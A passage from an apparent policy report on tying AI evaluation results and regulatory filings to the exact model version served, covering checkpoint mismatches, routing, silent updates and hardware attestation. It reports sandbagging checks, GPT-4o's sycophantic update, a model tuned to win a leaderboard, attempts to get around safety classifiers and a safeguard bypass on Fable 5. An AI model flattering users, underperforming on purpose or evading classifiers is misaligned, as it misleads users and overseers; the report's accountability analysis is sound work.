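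Some test results combine several checkpoints. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from four versions: two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and one other, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. If the four contributed equally, only about 250 transcripts came from the final snapshot, and a problem that appeared only there would look a quarter as common in the pooled results as it was in that snapshot. Pooling is a reasonable way to search for a problem during development, but a filing would need a separate result for each snapshot.

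### OpenAI's o3

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, announced that OpenAI's new model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent within a compute budget of 10,000 dollars (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize tested the released model on the same kind of puzzles and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On a semi-private set of 100 tasks, o3 scored 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. At medium, it returned only 93 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60 per cent,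 far below the December result. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 tasks and got 82 per cent of them right. ARC Prize left that figure off its leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

The two versions differed in so many ways that nobody can attribute the fall to any single difference. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products, and added image input. It had also trained the preview on 75 per cent of the first ARC-AGI dataset, but hadn't trained the released model directly on it. Customers also couldn't buy as much computing time per question as the preview had used. More computing time can raise a score without any change to the weights, as it did for the preview, which gained almost 12 percentage points.

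OpenAI disclosed the change, and ARC Prize now calls the December version o3-preview. But a filing that listed only "o3: 76 per cent on ARC-AGI" would have hidden it. The score was accurate in December, but in April readers would probably have taken it to describe the released model, which scored 41 or 53 per cent. To prevent this, the filing would need to include the hash of the tested checkpoint, the reasoning setting and the compute limit.

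### Llama 4 Maverick

On the leaderboard LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 64 per cent of the time. When Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", according to the launch text reproduced by the blogger Willison.

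When users asked about the result, LMArena replied that Meta had customised the rated version to please human voters and should have made this clearer (reply reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons and promised to add the released model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* noted that the published answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

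The released Maverick then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user's post embedded in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* showed it in 32nd place. According to AiNews, Meta told TechCrunch that the experimental version was optimised for chat. A few weeks later, in remarks that Willison quoted, Mark Zuckerberg said that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version to reach the top of the leaderboard, and that the released model had no such tuning.

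The entry on LMArena was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the launch text included the word "experimental", so Meta had not concealed that there was a second version. But readers could not tell how it differed from the released one, or how much the difference affected the rating. A filing under the name "Llama 4 Maverick" would have omitted even the word "experimental".

Anyone can download the released Maverick and hash its weights, so if Meta had filed the hash of the version it submitted, users could have discovered the mismatch as soon as they had the files. They would still have had to compare the two versions' answers to learn whether the difference mattered.

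### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher results for a newer checkpoint with the same name. The Opus 5 results in this table come from the July system card:

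| Tested version | Published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, early checkpoints | July 2026 | 8 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The change came to light because AISI reported it. In April, AISI had called the model only Claude Mythos Preview, so readers had no reason to suspect that there were two versions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint from the "April" version, which Anthropic gave to the partners in its security programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. It attributes AISI's later results to the April version. The result AISI published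 in April therefore described an older checkpoint than the one the partners were already using.

The early checkpoint and the April version were both called Mythos Preview, which confused a public argument about whether the model was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks. Both sides could cite genuine results, because some benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

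The results don't show that the newer checkpoint caused the whole rise from three successes to six. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer one would still get six or more about 18 per cent of the time. Results also depend on the set-up. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and found in April that performance was still improving at that limit. In separate experiments, models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. It is also unclear from the two posts whether the prompts and the agent software, which lets the model use tools, stayed the same.

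AISI attributes the stronger results to the newer checkpoint, and Cooling Tower supports that explanation. The improvement was probably real, but ten attempts are too few to show how large it was.

A filing that gave only "Mythos Preview, 3 of 10" would have understated what the partners' version could do. Including the hash of each tested checkpoint would have shown that the versions were different. For a fair comparison, the filing would also need to give the token budget, the version of the agent software and the number of attempts.

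### One set of weights under two names

Even when the checkpoint matches, a safety result can be applied to the wrong product. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. A declaration of compute or training data can therefore use one weight hash for both, but a safety claim needs a separate configuration hash for each.

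Even "Mythos 5.1" doesn't identify one configuration. Anthropic describes it in one passage as having more permissive safeguards than Fable and in another as having none. Anthropic ran the cyber evaluations of Mythos with safeguards off, but in one behavioural audit it used every classifier (a filter that judges whether a request or answer is dangerous) except those for cyberattacks. A third product, Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, also uses these weights and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Anthropic states in each part of the system card whether it tested Mythos or Fable, but readers have to check each test to find out which filters were on.

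### Several models under one name

Fable 5.1 also shows the opposite pattern, since three sets of weights can answer under that name, depending on what the user asks. When its classifiers flag a request as a possible cyberattack, most interfaces pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, flagged requests about biology or AI research went to Opus 5.

Anthropic reports no cyber results for Fable because the classifiers fired consistently in its cyber evaluations, making its performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. A filing that listed only the hash of Fable's weights would therefore identify the wrong model for many of the answers that most concern a regulator. Listing only the hash of Opus 4.8 would also be wrong, because Fable, the stronger model, answers any request the classifiers miss.

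The fallback also affects ordinary safety results. Anthropic audited the complete system in about 720 simulated investigations per model, compared with about 4,100 in its main audit. Behaviour got slightly worse on several measures when an older, less well-behaved model took over, which a test of Fable's weights alone would have missed. The older model was also less capable of helping with anything dangerous, though.

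Ristea and Mavroudis count the account tier and the request path as part of the context, so the name can refer to different models within a single day, even if Anthropic updates nothing. A filing for a product like this needs the hashes of all the models that can answer, the routing rules, and the classifiers' thresholds. If each response also included the identifier of the model that produced it, an official could connect an incident to one of those hashes.

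Reasoning modes need less documentation than separate checkpoints. The low and medium settings of o3 gave scores 12 points apart under the same model name. A filing can cover this difference by listing one weight hash and a result for each setting, if it also states the compute limit.

### Another company's model inside the product

Birch, the company that licensed Finch 1, might train it further on code and sell the result as Wren. Customers would see only the new name. The weights would also have a new hash, so a filing for Wren would need both that hash and the hash of the Finch checkpoint Birch started from.

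The EU's summary of training content has a field for "model dependencies", where Birch could name Finch if it had to publish a summary. In its summary for Opus 5, Anthropic entered "Not applicable". Outsiders couldn't tell a false entry of this kind from a true one. If Birch's extra training is small enough, Birch may not count as a provider under the European Commission's one-third criterion, and then it may not have to publish a summary.

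Tests for common ancestry require both sets of weights, and Wren's customers have neither. The official could ask Alder and Birch for the files, but she would first need some reason to suspect a connection. If sellers had to name the base model and give its hash, however little training they had added, nobody would need to investigate where a model came from.

### When a bridging test is enough

Developers have good reason not to repeat every test on every checkpoint. Most checkpoints never reach a customer. One AISI network test takes ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, up to a billion in total. Repeating Trajectory Labs' work on 20 checkpoints would take about 2,000 hours of skilled labour. When a model doesn't advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic skips some of its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

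The alternative is a bridging test, a shorter test that the developer runs on both the tested checkpoint and the released one to show that the longer test's results still apply. Anthropic argues that results carry over between checkpoints for Opus 5's safeguards, writing that they "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots" and that it is confident the results represent the final model.

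That is plausible for a filter that reads only the text of a conversation, since the filter stays the same when the main model changes. It is less obvious for a filter that depends on the model's weights, such as the first stage of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard. This stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Further training can change those numbers, so a developer with a similar design should check that the probe still catches the same requests. Anthropic could support its argument by publishing the probe's detection rates on the earlier and final snapshots.

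For capabilities, the number of runs matters most. If two checkpoints succeed in shares p₁ and p₂ of n attempts each, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For AISI's results of 3 and 6 out of 10, the formula gives a difference of 30 percentage points, plus or minus 42. The formula is crude for so few attempts, but good enough to show that the uncertainty is large. To reduce the margin to 10 points when both success rates are near 50 per cent, a tester would need about 190 attempts per checkpoint. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is 19 billion tokens per checkpoint. With short tasks of 100,000 tokens, the same number of attempts would take 19 million. Bridging tests will therefore have to consist mostly of short tasks.

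Short tasks help only if scores on them can still improve. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite every time. Two such models would score the same on those tasks, even if one were much better at attacking a whole network. Epoch AI gives this as one reason early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were misleading. A bridging test should leave room for both higher and lower scores.

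It is harder to show that test results on rare failures carry over from one checkpoint to another. The contractor Gray Swan made 150 automated attempts on each of its tasks against the safeguards of Opus 5, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above about 2 per cent for that attacker on any given task. A test of this size could still miss a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent between snapshots. Anthropic's internal monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers, along with a few related behaviours, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions from Opus 5. To show that a new checkpoint stays below that rate, Anthropic would need about 30,000 completions with no cases.

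How much evidence a bridge needs also depends on how the model may have changed. A developer that claims a model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack has to show that the released checkpoint is no stronger than the tested one. The o3 preview would have been a cautious stand-in because it outperformed the release, but the first Mythos Preview checkpoint would not have been. For a claim about refusals, the developer has to show that the released model does not refuse less than the tested one.

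The most useful evidence would be a record of how well bridging tests have worked before. Anthropic already evaluates several snapshots of each model, so it could publish results for pairs of snapshots on which it ran both the short and the full tests, and count how often the short test missed an important change. It should choose the tasks and the acceptable difference before it sees the results, and file the hashes of both checkpoints. A regulator could then occasionally pick a release at random and repeat the full tests on it.

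The remaining work would be manageable, because Anthropic already runs most of its own evaluations on the final snapshot. Bridges would be needed mainly for the long outside tests, which for Opus 5 were AISI's network attacks and the attempts to break the safeguards.

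## When the name stays and the service changes

A developer can test exactly the weights it releases and still change the service later. If the name stays the same, customers' software keeps working, and someone reading the earlier safety results has no reason to think they are out of date. This counts as a silent update even if the developer announces it, because the identifier doesn't show the change.

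Alder could change the service behind the name Finch in two ways. It could keep the weights and change something around them, such as a filter, the system prompt or the serving software, or it could serve different weights under the same name. A filter change can make only the safety results out of date, while new weights can also make the compute declaration wrong.

### How one name comes to cover several systems

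Providers use aliases to move customers to new weights. Google, for example, pointed gemini-flash-latest at gemini-3-flash-preview on 21 January 2026 and at gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May. The word "latest" in such a name gives customers at least some warning.

A redirect can also change which model a specific-looking name reaches. On 9 March, Google shut down gemini-3-pro-preview and redirected that name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. In January, it had pointed the alias gemini-pro-latest at gemini-3-pro-preview. Unless Google had moved the alias in the meantime, requests to gemini-pro-latest were now redirected twice.

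In a staged rollout, the provider gives a new version to some users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Until the rollout ends, one name refers to two systems, and which one a user gets depends on their account or on chance. The new version may have new weights or only a new filter.

Configurations can also vary by place. Ristea and Mavroudis list jurisdiction-specific deployments and account-specific policies among the ordinary practices that make a name ambiguous. On Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page, the identifier gemini-3.8-flash covers a global service and separate American and European ones, so a reader can't tell from the identifier whether the three differ. An official in Brussels should therefore send her test requests through the European service.

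### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one silent update in unusual detail. The update, released in late April 2025, made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The cause was new training that combined several candidate improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

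Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked safety, had experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The evaluations looked good and the users liked it. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it, a decision the company later called wrong.

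Within a week, several configurations answered under the same name:

| Date in 2025 | What answered as GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version, except for the small test group |
| 24–25 April | The earlier or the new version, as the rollout spread |
| 26–27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April | The new version with a changed system prompt, as a quick remedy |
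| 28–29 April | Either version, as the rollback spread |
| By 2 May | The earlier version |

The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. It reached free users before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), so on 29 April the two groups could get different answers to the same question.

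OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new training, under the same name. A test report on "GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025" could therefore describe any of three configurations. Researchers who had used a dated snapshot through the API were probably better off, since OpenAI's account of the changes covers only ChatGPT.

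Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the name still denotes the same model, from product drift, where it denotes another. The episode doesn't fit neatly into either category, because OpenAI regarded each version as GPT-4o although the weights had changed. A simpler test for a filing is whether the weight hash would have changed. The update and the rollback would have changed it, but Sunday night's system prompt would not.

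### Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 without changing its weights. It released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

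When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Facchini, citing Anthropic's documents, reports that the weights were unchanged.

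A safety test from the first three days after release would not have covered the new classifier. Even an ordinary coding benchmark might have given different results after the change, because more of the tasks would have gone to Opus 4.8. For 19 days in between, no model was available under the name Fable 5.

On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a different model, gemini-3.8-flash. It had made 3.7 Flash generally available only eight weeks earlier. Google's changelog has no earlier warning of the redirect, and Google was still announcing a new feature for 3.7 Flash on 1 September.

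Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares the two models on seven benchmarks. The newer model did better on six and very slightly worse on the seventh. It scored 90.8 per cent on Terminal-bench 2.1, up from 81.6, and 38.1 on a banking test, up from 30.9. Most customers probably welcomed the redirect, but a bank that had approved 3.7 Flash after its own tests was now using a model it hadn't tested. Whether the two count as one model in an EU filing depends on whether Google developed both from the same large pre-training run.

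With xAI's Grok, outsiders couldn't even establish what had changed. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which xAI later deployed as a remedy. They consider the audit trail effectively broken. That may go too far, because xAI's internal records could still show which version ran when. But without those records, a tester who found that Grok no longer produced such images couldn't tell whether xAI had retrained the model or added a filter. A filter would leave the ability in the weights, so another product using the same weights without the filter might still produce the images.

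### One audit, repeated after a year

In New York City, employers can rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year. Facchini tested whether an audit result lasts that long, using a related task in which a language model reads a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how much, in euros.

Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins, and each appeared with an elite and a less prestigious university in each of three countries, giving 216 profiles. To audit a model once, Facchini submitted each profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls. The audits took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. In the October round, the models also judged five other pitches.

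Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's pinned gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way a year later. The prompts were identical to the byte. The table gives some of the measured effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the typical spread of the amounts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

| Effect on the amount in GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
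|---|---|---|---|
| Elite instead of other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female instead of male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French instead of White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese instead of US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British instead of US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966. A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured gave p = 0.005, so if nothing had changed, differences this large would appear in about one comparison in 200.

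The change in the overall pattern is a more reliable finding than the change in any single effect. Each name appears in 150 of the 5,400 calls, and the French group has only six names, so a few unusual names could account for much of a result. When Facchini treated the names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine effects, none of the individual changes remained significant.

The October repeat supports it, since GPT-4.1 gave almost the same results as five weeks earlier. Other models changed more. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, with the same model name in every response. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, after rising from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single audit in September. Facchini repeated each model only once, so nobody knows how much the results normally vary between runs.

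The study also can't show what caused the change in GPT-4.1. In 2025 Facchini's software didn't save the model name returned with each response, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. The only evidence of which model answered is the saved program that sent the requests. Even with complete records, nobody could tell from the answers alone whether the serving software or the weights had changed. Facchini, the sole author, developed the hypothesis that the model had changed after collecting both sets of data, and presents the result as consistent with the theory rather than as a confirmatory test. The study is still reasonable evidence that identical requests to a pinned identifier got different answers a year apart.

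The other three models were no longer available, so Facchini tested their successors. The hosting company Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-request service on 14 May 2026, Mistral retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash a day later. In all 16 audits with the original pitch, founders from elite universities got more money, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

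DeepSeek's new model also favored founders from elite universities in a different way. Among the founders it funded, those from elite universities got 9,403 euros more than the others, down from 30,435 euros more with the old model. But the gap between the two groups in the share who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have reported an improvement.

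Facchini suggests auditing whole classes of models, because the bias persists when a provider replaces one model with another. This would work for a general warning that language models favour elite universities. But a filing that gives the size of an effect needs to identify the version. The DeepSeek result suggests that even the choice of what to measure may need review after each replacement.

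### What the providers promise

To find out how much warning customers get, Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documents of the five model providers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The stated notice for retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months:

| Company | Stated notice | What happened to models in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027: 3 months |
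| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 to remain until at least 1 September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date documented |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

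None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day notice period is in its documentation, which it can edit, but not in its commercial terms. OpenAI's customers can terminate if the company materially reduces the functionality, but terminating doesn't get them the old model back.

Facchini also concluded from the documents that providers disclose redirects in changelogs and on deprecation pages, not in the responses that customers' software receives. The October audit didn't test what a redirected response contains, because it requested gemini-3.8-flash by its own name.

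One person coded the 43 passages in a single round, with help from a language model, but Facchini published the coding table with the address of every page so others can check the classification. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms in private contracts.

Three months' notice is enough to schedule a new audit before the old model disappears, so Facchini seems to apply the wrong test in objecting that no notice period covers the year between the two audits. The bigger problem is that these periods apply only to retirements and replacements. OpenAI says it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's answers, but Facchini found no dates for these changes.

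### OpenAI's system_fingerprint

One field in OpenAI's responses was supposed to reveal changes of this kind. The field, system_fingerprint, contains a short label for the configuration that produced the answer, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a new label as a sign that something had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested how well this works. From 11 March to 10 May 2026 they repeatedly sent batches of 100 identical requests to six model names, always from the same account and with the same settings. They collected 69,600 labels, 11,600 for each name:

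| Model name | Share of the commonest label | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the pinned names returned dozens of labels. Suppose an official picks two of the collected responses for one name at random and compares them. If pᵢ is the share of label i, the probability that the two labels match is

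Σ pᵢ² ≤ p_max × Σ pᵢ = p_max

where p_max is the share of the commonest label. The labels therefore match in at most 18.8 per cent of cases for the steadiest name and at most 7.2 per cent for gpt-4.1. A mismatch between the label in an old audit and the one in today's response is what she should expect anyway.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which labels belong to which weights, so the results don't establish whether OpenAI changed the weights behind gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 at all, let alone 162 times. The label depends on the whole serving system, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what determines it. Suppose Alder runs Finch 2 on 40 groups of machines, each of which uses four versions of the serving software over two months. If Alder's label combines the group with the software version, users will see up to 160 labels for a single set of weights.

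Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is stable. But they define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and a new label doesn't show that a difference is material. They have shown that the field is useless as a reference for an audit, but it is still unclear whether the service behind a pinned name changed in a way that matters.

The labels give some evidence of which snapshot an alias points to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 labels with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94 per cent of that snapshot's labels, and none with the other two snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, in which the alias pointed to the August version. An outsider who collected labels regularly could probably notice when an alias moved to another snapshot. However, OpenAI now marks the label field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't have it.

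### Why providers keep the name

Providers have good reasons to change a service without renaming it, and the strongest is to fix safety problems. If Anthropic had offered the new classifier only under a new name and kept the old one running, everyone who hadn't updated their software would have stayed on the version with the known bypass. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reached ChatGPT users late on a Sunday night, a day before the rollback began.

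Keeping an old version available also takes up capacity, because machines have to hold its weights in memory however few people use it. In September 2026, Google limited access to its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, to ensure enough capacity for existing and new applications. Google doesn't give a reason for redirecting 3.7 Flash, but moving everyone to one version would also free up machines.

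A redirect also prevents outages. If Google had switched off 3.7 Flash, software that requested it would have stopped working. But an error would be better for evidence, because the customer would learn at once that the audited model is gone. Providers could offer an optional setting that makes a request fail whenever the exact version isn't available, which a bank would probably turn on but the makers of a recipe app would not.

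Providers change filters, prompts and software for routine maintenance. If each change required a new name, customers would have to keep editing their programs. Many would switch to aliases to avoid the work, and then they would know even less about what they were using.

### Which changes a filing should record

Alder could keep the name Finch and still record each change in a dated log. How much detail a change needs depends on which declarations it can make false:

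| Change | Compute and data declaration | Safety results | When to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under the old name | New weight hash; updated compute and data | Full tests or a bridging test | Before the first user gets them |
| Same weights in a different number format | New weight hash; same compute | Bridging test | Before the first user gets them |
| New filter, system prompt or routing rule | No change | Bridging test | Before release; the same day for an urgent fix |
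| Staged rollout or regional difference | As for the underlying change | Separate results for each version | At the start and end, with the groups or regions |
| Rollback | Points back to the earlier entry | Earlier results apply if the whole configuration is back | The same day |
| Different machines or serving software | No change | Occasional spot checks | In Alder's internal log |

Alder should be able to make urgent fixes without prior approval if it logs each change the same day and supplies the tests within a fixed period, such as two weeks. Waiting for approval would leave a known weakness open.

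A staged rollout needs a log entry before it starts, even if it reaches only 1 per cent of users, because those users will get answers from the new version. An A/B test that Alder abandons after three days should also stay in the log. If someone complains about an answer from those days, the abandoned version may have produced it.

The log should record every change of weights, whether or not Alder considers it important. The EU code leaves that judgement to the provider for safety reports, and the GPT-4o update shows the weakness of this approach. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and had good test results, so it might honestly have decided that nothing needed reporting. A rule requiring an entry for every change would have covered the update without anyone having to foresee the flattery.

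The log would have a manageable number of entries if it left out backend changes. At the rate OpenAI describes, GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have needed about five entries a year for major updates, plus some for changes to prompts and filters. Reporting every new backend label would have produced 163 entries in two months for a single pinned version of GPT-4.1, and a regulator could not have used them.

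The same problem affects Facchini's recommendation that companies repeat an audit when they see a deprecation notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. Notices and redirects are good triggers, but OpenAI's fingerprint field currently changes so often that companies would have to repeat the audit after almost every request.

A more useful label would have two parts, one for the weights and one for the filters, system prompt and routing. Each part would refer to an entry in the log. Facchini also wants every response labeled with the version that produced it, which would let the official trace a complaint to a log entry even during a rollout.

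Alder might object that attackers could use the label to find out when it had changed a filter. It could instead give each response a random reference number and let only the regulator and authorised auditors look up the matching log entry. It would have to keep the entries for as long as anyone might investigate an answer, which would take a few dozen bytes of storage per response.

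## Proof from the provider that the filed weights are being served

A version label in each response would help trace an incident, but the official would have to trust Alder to label it correctly. Alder could support the label with a statement signed by the hardware, a mathematical proof, or a log that lets an inspector rerun the request.

### Hardware attestation

Many recent server processors and GPUs can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that is designed to keep out even the machine's operator. The chip can also sign a statement about what the machine has loaded, which is called an attestation. For Finch 2, the procedure would run as follows:

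1. A server starts in protected mode, and the processor hashes the operating system and the serving software as they load. These hashes are the measurement.
2. The serving software reads the weight files and computes their hash.
3. It generates a signing key inside the protected area and passes the public half, with the weight hash, to the processor.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the public key and the weight hash with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The GPU signs a statement about its own state.
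5. For each request, the serving software uses its own key to sign the weight hash, the request and the answer together.
6. A verifier checks all the signatures, compares the measurement with the software she expects, and compares the weight hash with the filed one.

The processor measures only the program, which in turn measures the weights. A program could report the filed hash while loading different weights, so the verifier has to know what the measured program does, ideally from its source code.

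*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that binds the answer to the model with one last signature:

σ = Sign(H(q, σ_in, σ_M, y), n)

Here q is the query, y is the output, σ_M is an earlier signature over the weight hash, and σ_in is a signature over the hash of any private input. The number n is used only once, so a provider can't present an old signature as a new one. The weight hash in this design covers the base model and its adapter, so Alder couldn't load an undeclared adapter beside the filed weights.

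Microsoft already runs a service of this kind, Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that the service runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and has a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt. This policy covers more of the served configuration than a weight hash does. If Alder published such a policy for Finch with the hashes from its filing, customers' software could refuse to send requests to any machine that didn't match. A policy that gave only version names would be much less useful, because Alder decides which weights "Finch 2" refers to.

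### KNOX

The AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where companies can test AI systems before release. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a prototype that runs inside TEEs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail.

One model plans the task and another carries it out. Before each tool call, a monitor compares the call with the plan and blocks it if they differ, and a third model judges whether disclosures of personal data comply with privacy law. KNOX records all of this in a hash chain, much like the one for a training run. At the end, the hardware signs a statement containing the chain's last value. A regulator can then recompute the chain and check that the weight hash for every inference belongs to the model the developer claims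 to have used.

The hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds and each further signature about 0.1 milliseconds. Including record-keeping, KNOX added less than 1 per cent to the running time of runs that lasted from about 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes. The models had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, but signing time doesn't depend on model size.

KNOX also shows how the measurement can miss a setting. It restricts what the agent may do on the machine, with different restrictions for each prompt, but the hardware statement describes the machine as it was at launch. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the statement alone can't confirm that the restrictions were in force, and they suggest adding them to the measurement. Alder would also have to add any filter or system prompt that it loads after the server starts.

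### What protected mode costs

The figures for KNOX exclude the overhead of protected mode. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks that put this overhead below 7 per cent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives the same limit for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and reports almost no overhead for one with 70 billion. The overhead comes from encrypting the data that pass between the processor and the GPU.

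*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found much larger losses, with throughput falling by 17.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and 21.1 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. At the higher figure, Alder would need about 27 per cent more machines to serve the same traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and configuration brought protected inference almost level with ordinary inference on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Alder would have to measure the loss for Finch, but it doesn't look prohibitive.

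Model size may be more of an obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes current implementations as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Finch is much smaller, at 200 GB.

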